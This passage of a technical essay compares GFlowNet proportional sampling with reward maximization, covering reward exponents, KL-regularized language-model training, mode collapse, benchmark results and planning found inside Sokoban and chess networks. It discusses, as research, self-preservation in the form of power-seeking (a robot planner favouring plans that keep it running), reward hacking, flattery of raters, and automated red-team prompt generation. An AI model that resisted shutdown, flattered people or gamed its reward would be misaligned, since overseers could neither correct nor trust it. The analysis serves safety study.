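This protection depends on the errors being rare. If the scoring network overrates every molecule that contains a certain fragment, and those molecules account for half of the total reward, half of the samples will contain the fragment. Likewise, a sampler trained on human approval would flatter people in proportion to flattery's share of the total approval, and would do so in more ways than a maximizer would.

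The protection also depends on how people use the samples. Someone who draws four times from the two-letter sampler and keeps the highest-scoring sample gets {a,b} 94 percent of the time, although each draw produces it only half the time. Drug designers do this when they test a batch of molecules and develop the best one.

### The reward exponent

Many GFlowNet projects do not sample in proportion to the raw reward. They raise it to a power β, the reward exponent, and sample in proportion to R(x)<sup>β</sup>. *TacoGFN* (2023), which designs molecules to fit a given protein, simply writes R(x)<sup>β</sup> in place of R(x) in the trajectory balance loss. The effect in the two-letter example is large:

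| Reward exponent | {a} | {b} | {a,b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 16 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The useless molecule's share of the samples grows even faster as the exponent rises, from 1 percent at an exponent of 2 to half at 3 and 99 percent at 4. The argument for mildness therefore holds only at low exponents.

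Some published exponents are high. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) used exponents of 1 and 16 in its molecule tasks, and describes the exponent as a way to focus sampling on high-reward regions. At an exponent of 16, a molecule that scores 0.9 is between six and seven times as likely to be sampled as one that scores 0.8.

A sampler trained with a high exponent can still produce many different objects if many score close to the maximum, as can happen in a space as large as that of small molecules. *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (2023) trained GFlowNets on three molecular scores with various exponents and drew 5,000 molecules from each. The number of clearly distinct high-scoring molecules rose with the exponent.

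High exponents make training harder. *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) addresses this by training one network for a range of exponents, with the exponent given as an input. The hope is that what the network learns at low exponents, where training is easier, will carry over to high ones. A user can then move the network from mild sampling towards maximizing by changing that input, without further training.

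In soft reinforcement learning, the exponent is the reward's weight relative to entropy. As it grows, the target distribution gradually concentrates on the best-scoring objects, with no threshold at which sampling turns into something else. In the limit, the sampler is a maximizer that breaks ties at random.

### The target of a reinforcement-learned language model

KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the usual kind for language models, has the same dial. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the reference model, r(x) the score of a text x, and λ the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then maximizes

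$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, drew attention to the form of the best policy:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

The proof is the same as in the previous section, with different symbols. This distribution is the trained model's sampling target. If we call e<sup>r(x)</sup> the reward of a text, the target is proportional to the reference model's probability of the text times that reward to the power 1/λ, so a weaker penalty (smaller λ) means a higher exponent on the reward.

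For example, suppose a model can solve a mathematics problem by algebra or by geometry. The reference model solves it by algebra 9 percent of the time and by geometry 1 percent, and otherwise gets it wrong. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.1, the weight of each right answer grows by a factor of e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000. The target is then 90 percent algebra, 10 percent geometry and 0.04 percent wrong answers.

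Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e<sup>r(x)/λ</sup> is the likelihood, and the trained model approximates the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that λ then sets the size of the update. The reward counts as nearly certain evidence when the penalty is weak, and as weak evidence when the penalty is strong.

Korbak and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the top-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and the search is exhaustive. Some methods that match a target without reinforcement learning work well, so they concluded that the training works because it matches a target. They also separated choosing a target from approximating it, since either can go wrong on its own. This comes close to the target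 thesis, though they were writing about fluent and varied text rather than agency.

Their result also weakens a possible argument for GFlowNets. If reinforcement-learned chatbots approximate posteriors too, the fact that a sampler targets a posterior isn't reassuring by itself. Any positive reward can serve as a likelihood. In the wet-grass example, the likelihood comes from an observation, and the posterior gives the probability of each explanation. When the reward is human approval, the posterior describes what the reference model would write given that people will like it, which doesn't indicate what is true. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for an agent's whole trajectory, so sampling from that posterior means behaving as the ideal reinforcement-learned agent would. To learn anything about agency from a posterior, we need to know what it is about and what evidence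 it is conditioned on.

### Why reinforcement-learned models repeat themselves

These models often lose their variety, which may seem odd if they are trained towards a distribution. Researchers call this mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of high-scoring outputs, and a collapsed model produces outputs from only one or a few modes.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, found the cause in the target itself. Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes Z:

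$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)}\, e^{(r(x) - r(y))/\lambda}$$

When λ is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low value. At that value, if the reference model assigns two texts equal probability and they score 1.00 and 0.99, the higher-scoring text becomes 22,000 times as likely as the other.

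But when two texts score the same, the exponential is 1 and their ratio is the same as in the reference model. Algebra remains nine times as common as geometry whatever the value of λ, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer solution more common. In both cases, a model with little variety has matched its target correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the target by raising the reward of good answers that the reference model finds unlikely. In the example, adding 0.22 (λ times log 9) to geometry's reward would make the two methods equally common. They report that this change made language models and chemical models more varied with no loss of quality.

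Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at what happens during training. They consider a learner that simply climbs towards higher expected reward, and show that the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here a is the advantage, the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. At the start, algebra and geometry have the same advantage of 0.9. But the model tries algebra nine times as often, so training reinforces it nine times as strongly, and the gap widens.

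Sinha and colleagues claim that collapse is inevitable regardless of entropy regularization, which is too strong. An entropy or KL term changes the learner's optimum, and the formula for π* shows that this optimum can be as spread out as one likes. The policy also doesn't drift in a task where every outcome earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the frequency with which the model currently produces it. This cancels the extra reinforcement that common outcomes get from being sampled more often, and training settles where probability is proportional to reward. They therefore reach the GFlowNet target with a small change to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt.

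Minimizing KL(π ‖ target) penalizes mode collapse, although the direction of the divergence is another common explanation for it. Collapsing onto one of two equal modes gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, and the only minimum is an exact match. *TMPO* (2026), which applies trajectory matching to diffusion models, is therefore wrong to say that a policy trained this way can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". *TMPO* also guarantees that if the divergence in the other direction is below δ, no probability is off by more than √(δ/2), but this follows from Pinsker's inequality, which holds in both directions. The practical problem is that a policy that learns only from its own samples may stop visiting a mode and then get no training signal from it.

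### Experiments with language models

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of how the two objectives differ. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Before fine-tuning, it strongly favoured some numbers, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. GFlowNet training reduced this to 0.0000975. PPO taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed. We should expect this, because every valid number earns the same reward, so a more even distribution would not increase the average reward. It would, however, score higher under the entropy-regularized PPO described in the previous section.

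Hu and colleagues also trained a GFlowNet to sample chains of reasoning. A language model can easily score a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer together, but it can't easily sample the chains that lead to a known answer. They used the joint score as the GFlowNet's reward. On an arithmetic task with 50 worked examples, the GFlowNet outperformed both PPO and ordinary supervised training by 63 percent. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with only 10 labelled examples, it beat supervised training by 10.9 percentage points.

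*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) later applied trajectory balance to ordinary chatbot training, with the same target as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Trajectory balance allows training on stored answers, so several processors generated answers while another trained on them. The main benefit was speed. On school mathematics problems, training ran nearly 50 times as fast as with VinePPO, the only competing method with comparable accuracy.

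They also trained models to write prompts that provoke harmful responses from another model. Developers use such prompts to find weaknesses. With GPT-2 as the attacker and 64 processors, the prompts were varied, and 97.6 percent of them succeeded. Varied outputs are clearly not always mild, because if the reward is for doing harm, a sampler that covers all the modes finds more ways of doing it.

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared a trajectory balance method with standard reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. For mathematics, they trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. For programming, they started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to reason.

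| Method | Mathematics, 32B | Mathematics, 7B | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.3% | 32.0% | 35.1% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 32.5% | 32.8% |
| FlowRL | 48.4% | 35.6% | 37.4% |

PPO beat FlowRL on only two of the six mathematics benchmarks, AMC 2023 at both model sizes and AIME 2024 with the larger model. But GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave FlowRL's solutions nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's.

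The cause of the gains is less clear. Zhu and colleagues describe FlowRL as a shift from maximizing reward to matching a distribution, but the target in the basic version of their loss is the reference model times e<sup>15r</sup>, where r is the reward rescaled within each group of eight answers. By the formula above, KL-regularized reinforcement learning with a λ of 1/15 has the same target. This target also strongly favors right answers. If half of a group is correct, r is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so the target raises the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one by a factor of e<sup>30</sup>, about ten trillion.

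The loss that Zhu and colleagues use has an even sharper target. To keep long answers from destabilizing training, it divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length but leaves the reward unchanged. Among answers of L tokens, the loss therefore reaches zero only if the reference model is reweighted by e<sup>15Lr</sup>, with an exponent L times as large as it would be without the division. Presumably no training run gets near this target. Other engineering choices also mattered a great deal. Removing importance sampling, which corrects for slightly outdated training data, lowered the 7B model's average from 35.6 to 26.7 percent, well below PPO and GRPO.

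Sinha and colleagues later tested FlowRL on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, and measured the share of the valid answers that each trained model found:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D reconstruction | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with rewards divided by frequency | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL did no better than GRPO overall, and a modified GRPO had by far the widest coverage. The ratio formula suggests why. All valid answers earn the same reward, so a target that includes the reference model still gives the highest probability to the answers that were most likely under that model. Dividing by frequency removes this bias. Evidently, training with a GFlowNet loss does not produce a GFlowNet's variety unless the target distribution is itself varied.

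### Does matching a distribution reduce reward hacking?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, as the useless molecule does. If proportional sampling is safer in practice than maximizing reward, it should lead to less reward hacking. None of the experiments above measures this directly.

The closest experiment is by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts using one learned reward model, then judged the summaries with a separate, larger one that they treated as the ground truth. A model that had merely exploited flaws in the first reward model should have done worse with the second. The models trained with trajectory balance and PPO both had a win rate of 0.86 and had moved about equally far from the reference model. This tie is unsurprising because both methods were trained towards the same kind of target,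 so the result is weak evidence about how a mild target compares with a sharp one.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a finding that, at a given distance from the reference model, models trained with an explicit KL penalty earned more of the reward they were trained on, but no more of the true reward, than models whose training was stopped early. A better test for GFlowNets would train samplers at several exponents, and a maximizer, on the same flawed reward while also tracking a trustworthy measure. The molecule arithmetic implies that rare errors would do little harm at low exponents but take over quite suddenly as the exponent rises. Low exponents would not give the same protection against errors that affect a large share of the outputs.

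### Power-seeking without maximizing

A well-known argument for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns perfect maximizers. For most goals, the best policy stays switched on and keeps its options open, because most of the outcomes one might want can only be reached that way. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that the argument requires much less than perfect maximization, so a sampler does not escape it just by failing to maximize perfectly.

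They illustrate the idea with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death has utility 10, and survives in the other four. In both cases where it chooses death, swapping death's utility with either fruit's would make it choose survival.

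Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if it responds to such swaps. More exactly, let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The rule is retargetable n times over if, for every scoring that makes it favour A, n different shuffles of the scores each make it favour B. The shuffled scorings must all be distinct, and the rule must allow them as inputs. For such a rule, at least n times as many shuffles of any given scoring favour B as favour A. This holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A, as the two fruits contain two copies of the ghost.

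One such rule is Boltzmann choice, which picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a temperature. A GFlowNet has the same target distribution when its reward is the exponential of utility and its reward exponent is the inverse of the temperature. The theorem therefore covers a GFlowNet that samples outcomes perfectly, whatever the exponent. It also covers satisficing (choosing at random among the options that are good enough), quantilizing (choosing at random from some top fraction) and taking the best of several random draws.

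Sampling in proportion to reward does not weaken the average tendency to survive. Suppose the ghost, the cherry and the apple are given the rewards 1, 3 and 4 in all six orders. A proportional sampler survives with probability 7/8, 5/8 or 1/2, depending on whether the ghost gets the 1, the 3 or the 4. The average is 2/3, the same as for a maximizer and for a program that ignores the rewards and picks at random. The tendency arises because two of the outcomes, the cherry and the apple, mean survival and only the ghost means death. Turner and Tadepalli count the random program as retargetable too, so their theorem cannot show that a system is an agent.

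The theorem has other limits. "Most" scorings means most shuffles, counted equally, but designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. The rule must also be able to bring about the outcomes in question. For example, DQN, an early game-playing system, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game. No change of reward could have redirected it to the other rooms, so it was not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods produce more retargetable systems. Their warning about real AI depends largely on this speculation, which the theorem does not establish. They also consider retargetability over immediate actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes.

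Whether the result matters for a GFlowNet depends on what it samples. If it samples explanations of wet grass, a larger set of explanations will get more probability under most scorings, but proposing that the sprinkler was on doesn't keep any options open for the program. The result matters if the GFlowNet samples plans and the reward measures how the world turns out. Suppose it plans a week's work for the gardener's robot, with a reward for the state of the garden on Sunday. A robot that is still running on Saturday can bring about far more states of the garden than one that was switched off on Monday. If the network has learned to find plans for reaching those states, then under most shuffles of the rewards it will be more likely to sample plans that keep the robot running.

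## Does a good sampler have to look ahead?

A sampler needs some estimate of later rewards to choose its early steps correctly. But it can learn these estimates during training, so it doesn't have to look ahead by computing anything about later steps while it builds a sample.

### Flow as an estimate of the future

We can see where the estimate comes in by working backward through the two-letter example. Two rules are enough. The flow along a building step is the flow through the state it leads to, multiplied by the backward policy's probability for that step. The flow through an unfinished state is the sum of the flows along the steps that leave it. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the logarithms of these two rules are the standard equations of soft reinforcement learning with the corrected reward:

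$$Q(s, s') = \log P_B(s \mid s') + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{s'} e^{Q(s, s')}$$

V is the soft value of a state and Q is the soft value of taking a particular step. For a finished object, V is log R(x). V is therefore the logarithm of the flow through a state, and Q is the logarithm of the flow along a step.

With an even split, working backward from the rewards gives flows of 3 through a, 5 through b and 8 through the empty state, so the soft values are log 3, log 5 and log 8. The first value matches the definition of soft value as expected reward plus entropy. After a, the policy stops with probability 1/3, for a reward of log 1 = 0, and adds b with probability 2/3, for a reward of log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. The expected reward is 0.46 and the entropy of the choice is 0.64, which add up to 1.10, or log 3.

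A change in a late reward therefore changes the probabilities of the first choice. If the reward of {a} rose from 1 to 9, the flow through a would rise to 11 and the total flow to 16, so the network should choose a first with probability 11/16 instead of 3/8.

The flow through a state can be less than the total reward reachable from it, because the backward policy divides the reward of {a,b} between its two routes. Designers can choose this split. If they send three quarters of the reward through a, both first steps carry a flow of 4, and the network can choose its first letter by tossing a coin. However, only someone who knew the rewards would have picked three quarters, so the information about the future has moved into the backward policy. When there is only one way to build each object, as with text written from left to right, designers have no split to choose.

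The choice of loss doesn't matter either. A network trained by detailed balance outputs a flow for every state, while one trained by trajectory balance outputs only Z and its policies, but these contain the same information. The flow through a state is Z times the forward probabilities of the steps that lead there, divided by their backward probabilities. For the state a, that is 8 × 3/8 ÷ 1 = 3.

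### Planning as inference

Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, had equations like these well before GFlowNets. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) considered a system that drifts at random unless a controller intervenes. Each state carries a penalty. The controller can change the probabilities of the next state, but doing so adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the random drift. In his simplest example, the penalty is 1 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. The best controller biases the coin to land heads 27 percent of the time, because eliminating heads altogether would add a larger penalty than it removes.

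Todorov gave each state x a desirability z(x), which is larger the lower the total cost expected from there onward. The best controller moves to each next state with probability proportional to its desirability times its probability under the drift. Here are his equation for desirability and the corresponding one for flow, where q is a state's cost and p gives the probabilities of the drift:

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z(x'), \qquad F(s) = \sum_{s'} P_B(s \mid s')\, F(s')$$

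In both equations, each state's number is a weighted sum of the numbers for the states that can follow it. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes a state's desirability as a weighted sum over all trajectories that start there, and Mohammadpour and colleagues prove a similar result for the soft values of their GFlowNets. These sums cover the entire future, but a controller that already has the right desirabilities needs to compare only the states one step away. Todorov says the expected cost "compresses all relevant information about the future".

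Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats planning as inferring which actions were probably taken, given that every step of a trajectory succeeded. Each step either succeeds or fails, and a higher reward makes success more probable. The calculation runs backward from the last step. For each state, it finds the probability that every step from there on will succeed, and the logarithm of that probability is the soft value.

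When each action has only one possible result, GFlowNet training exactly matches soft reinforcement learning, so calling a GFlowNet an inference machine doesn't show that it isn't planning.

Inference and soft reinforcement learning can favour different actions when results are uncertain. Suppose a safe action leads to a state with a weight (the exponential of its soft value) of 5. A gamble leads to a weight of 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise to 0.001. Inference averages the weights, which gives the gamble about 10, so it picks the gamble twice as often as the safe action. Soft reinforcement learning averages the logarithms of the weights and favours the safe action by more than 4,000 to 1. Levine warns that the plain form of inference is optimistic and favours risk in this way, and he corrects it by preventing the inference from treating lucky outcomes as more likely than they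 are. A GFlowNet that builds molecules or hypotheses avoids the problem because its building steps have known results.

### Recall, search and preference

A network that starts with b five times in eight might be doing any of several things inside.

The sampler might use estimates learned in training, equivalent to 3 and 5, and turn them into probabilities without computing what could follow. Any looking ahead would have happened during training, when complete sequences reached their rewards and the loss adjusted the earlier steps. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a similar process, in which a network learns to reproduce step by step what a slower model does by scoring whole texts, as "compiling system 2 into system 1". Psychologists call slow, deliberate thought system 2 and fast, automatic thought system 1.

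The network might instead look ahead in the full sense, by searching. At each step, it would work out that b can lead to {b} or {a,b}, estimate the value of each, and add up the results.

Or the network might represent a preference about the world beyond the object, such as favouring b because of what a reader will do after seeing it. To do this, it would have to represent the reader and the effects of the output in some way, and neither is part of the two-letter task.

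Mathematically, the network only has to produce what correct recall would produce. It could still use search or have a preference about the world, because two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. But a preference that did not change any output during training would not lower the loss, so this kind of training gives no direct reason to expect one.

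A sampler that searches can have exactly the same output distribution as one that relies only on what it learned in training. Buesing, Heess and Weber (2019), in *Approximate Inference in Discrete Distributions with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a sampler that searches a tree of partly built objects and computes soft values from the results. With enough computation to search the whole tree, it samples exactly from the target distribution. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, proved that samples from their tree search for diffusion models approach the target distribution as the search continues without limit. A perfectly trained GFlowNet with the same target would have the same output distribution without any search.

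### When search pays

Recall is enough for the two-letter example, which has only three unfinished states. Larger tasks have far too many states for a network to visit them all in training, so it must estimate the flow through a new state from its resemblance to familiar ones. This works well if similar states have similar futures, but badly if changing one piece of a half-built object can cut off all the good ways to finish it. Sparse rewards also make estimation harder, because most practice sequences then end in failure and provide little information about where the good objects are. Under these conditions, trying out a few continuations can provide information that the learned estimate lacks.

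Looking ahead could help most in the early steps. Jain and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points in a plane and tested a common shortcut that estimates the value of an unfinished sample by guessing the finished sample in one step. The guesses were fairly accurate near the end of the process but no better than random near the start.

Search can also take a lot of computation. With ten options at each step, looking six steps ahead in every direction means examining a million continuations. A network that searches internally is also limited by its fixed number of layers, which caps how many calculations it can do in sequence in one pass. We should therefore expect learned search mainly in networks deep enough to perform it, on tasks where recall leaves large errors. Buesing and colleagues note that exact inference of this kind is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, a large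 family for which nobody knows a fast general method. Unless such a method exists, neither method can be exact on every large problem with a reasonable amount of computation.

How often the reward changes also matters. Training once takes less compute than searching every time if the reward is fixed and people want many samples. But when every user brings a new reward, the stored estimates are out of date, and searching may take less compute than retraining. GFlowNets are usually built for a fixed reward, which favours recalling stored estimates over searching.

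### Adding tree search to a GFlowNet

Designers can also add a separate search procedure to a sampler. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, repeatedly follows promising continuations from the current state and uses the results to update its estimates of earlier steps. It needs a way to predict the result of each step, which a GFlowNet's building rules provide.

*Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of tree search that estimates soft values. Suppose a network correctly estimates the flow towards a as 3 but wrongly estimates the flow towards b as 3 instead of 5. Without search, it would start with each letter half the time. If it correctly estimates the two flows leaving b as 3 and 2, a search that expands b replaces the wrong 3 with 3 + 2 = 5, and the probabilities become the correct 3/8 and 5/8. In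 the paper's experiments, the search improved the network's early estimates using only its later ones, without looking up the rewards of finished objects.

One test of the method used a four-dimensional grid with high rewards near the corners. The sampler approached its target after fewer practice sequences when it used search, and more rounds of search helped more. A network that learned from the results of search but sampled without it also beat the network that had never used search, so it had retained some of the benefit of looking ahead. In bit-string tasks with up to about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> states, adding search only at sampling time improved the match between probability and reward in every configuration, though sometimes only slightly.

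Search slowed sampling on the grid, where the network produced 35.8 batches per second without search, 14.0 with up to four rounds of search per step, and 6.3 with up to sixteen. Search therefore has to improve the samples enough to make up for producing fewer of them.

It can be hard to tell whether such gains come from looking ahead. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* warns that on some tasks its models may have benefited from the extra computation rather than from the continuations they examined. The gain that Morozov and colleagues still found without search at sampling time can't come from extra computation during sampling, though their network did get more computation in training.

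Search can favour high rewards over matching the GFlowNet's target distribution. In *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mixed the forward policy with a search that favours steps with a high average reward. In a molecule-design task, their method visited 964 states before its 100 best molecules had an average score above 7.5, compared with 6,425 for trajectory balance. On a grid task, it matched the target distribution less well than an ordinary GFlowNet, which they accepted because they wanted high scores early.

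A little of this greed helped more than a lot. With a weight of 0.2 on search in the mixture, the method had found 459 molecules scoring above 8 by step 40,000, compared with 105 at a weight of zero and 101 at 0.6. The paper attributes the low count at 0.6 to settling too early on regions that merely looked good.

Diffusion Tree Sampling shows more directly that looking ahead is compatible with either a mild target or a sharp one. Jain and colleagues turned their sampler into a search for the single best result by changing how it chooses among branches, while keeping the same tree and the same rule for computing values. This favours the target thesis, but it also means someone could turn a searching sampler into a maximizer with very little work.

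### Unfinished objects and the world

One might object that none of this is planning in the sense that matters for safety. When a GFlowNet builds an explanation of the wet grass, the "future" of state b is the explanations {b} and {a,b}. Searching over them is like considering how a sentence might end.

The objection holds for that case and for a sampler of weather forecasts rewarded only for fitting past data, even though the weather sampler has to represent what the weather may do next.

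The distinction between looking ahead over unfinished objects and looking ahead over the world disappears when the object is a plan and the reward depends on what the plan would achieve. If the letters are instructions to the gardener's robot, the flow through b estimates how good a garden the robot can still produce after the first instruction. To estimate this well on a realistic task, the network has to represent facts about soil, tools and the gardener. Looking ahead over unfinished plans therefore means predicting their effects on the world, even if the robot doesn't move until the plan is complete.

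It also fails when each step takes effect as soon as the network chooses it. In one of Todorov's examples, a machine wears out over 50 time steps while a controller decides how much to spend on repairs. Each state is the machine's actual condition, so desirability describes the machine's future. The same would be true of a sampler that sent each instruction to the robot immediately. Its instructions would then have uncertain results, and it would gamble if it used the plain form of inference in Levine's tutorial.

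Finally, the distinction fails when the reward for an explanation depends on how people react to it. The network could still build the explanation one word at a time, with no effect on anyone until it is finished. But the flow through a half-written explanation would include an estimate of how readers will react, and the network could improve that estimate by representing what persuades them.

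## Does planning inside trained networks depend on how they were trained?

Planning seems to depend more on the task than on the training method. Researchers have found detailed plans inside a network that learned a puzzle game by reinforcement learning, and shorter look-ahead inside networks that learned by copying a chess engine or by predicting text. But few experiments vary the training method while keeping the task fixed, and nobody appears to have looked for plans inside a GFlowNet.

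### How to find a plan inside a network

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model, usually a linear one, that predicts something from those numbers. If a probe can predict what the network will do at move 20 from its activations at move 1, those activations already contain information about move 20.

This is weak evidence on its own, because the probe may be computing the answer from the input, much as a good player could sometimes guess a later move by looking at the board. Researchers therefore run the same probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and check how much better it does on the trained network.

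The network might also contain the information but not use it. To check, researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) require both tests before they say that a network represents a plan that drives its actions. They define search separately, as generating several plans, predicting their results and picking the best, so a network can follow a plan without having searched for it.

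### Plans in a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network with a memory that learns the game by reinforcement learning. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It has no built-in search procedure or model of how the game works. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, finishing a level earns 10 points, placing a box earns 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that a network of this design solves 99.3 percent of a standard set of test levels after two billion training steps.

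Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square of the grid, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. For each prediction, the probes chose between the four directions and "never". Probes that used only a square's 32 activations did far better than probes that used the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

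As the network ran, these routes extended forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate as the network kept running.

Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They edited the network's activations so that the probe's output was "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits of a similar size in random directions.

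| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also appeared during training at about the time they became useful. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better their probes could read the plan in a copy, the more extra levels it solved when given time to compute before moving.

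Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on much harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Editing the plan redirected a box as intended 49 percent of the time. This rose to 82 percent when they tried every alternative direction and counted success in any of them, because the network tended not to follow edits that would have made the level unsolvable. The player also often walks in circles before committing to a plan. The plan changes 60 percent faster during these detours, so the network seems to have learned to use them as extra time for planning.

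In 2024 they doubted, with low confidence, that the network was searching, because they could not find any place where it stored the value of competing plans. A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. For each direction, certain activations represent that a box on a given square will move that way. The network's weights extend a planned route one square at a time. Where the route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

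Erasing the network's memory of these routes between moves lowered its success rate by 58 percent, while erasing the memory in its other channels lowered it by 10 percent. The same mechanism appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. This comes close to search, since the network holds competing routes and discards one, although the choice depends on fixed biases in the weights as well as on which route is better. In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* divided the Sokoban findings into a checklist of separate claims, including that several partial plans can grow in parallel.

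In Sokoban, as the training thesis predicts, training with a delayed reward and extensive trial and error produced an internal planner that nobody had designed. However, Sokoban also punishes short-sighted play unusually severely, so these experiments alone don't show whether the planning came from the reinforcement learning or from the game.

### Chess networks that learned from search

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which gives a probability for every legal move after one pass through its 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough.

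For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for instance by removing a pawn. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's run on the original, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. In the layer with the clearest effect, corrupting the square where the player's follow-up move would land, two turns later, was on average enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most important other square would on average have reduced the same probability only to 37 percent.

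A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92 percent accuracy from the trained network, compared with 15 percent from a network with random weights. This is good evidence of look-ahead along a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines.

Unlike the Sokoban player, which learned by trial and error, the network learned by supervised training on the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, according to Jenner and colleagues. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the training target for a position is the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The network resembles a GFlowNet in that it learns to match a distribution rather than maximize a reward.

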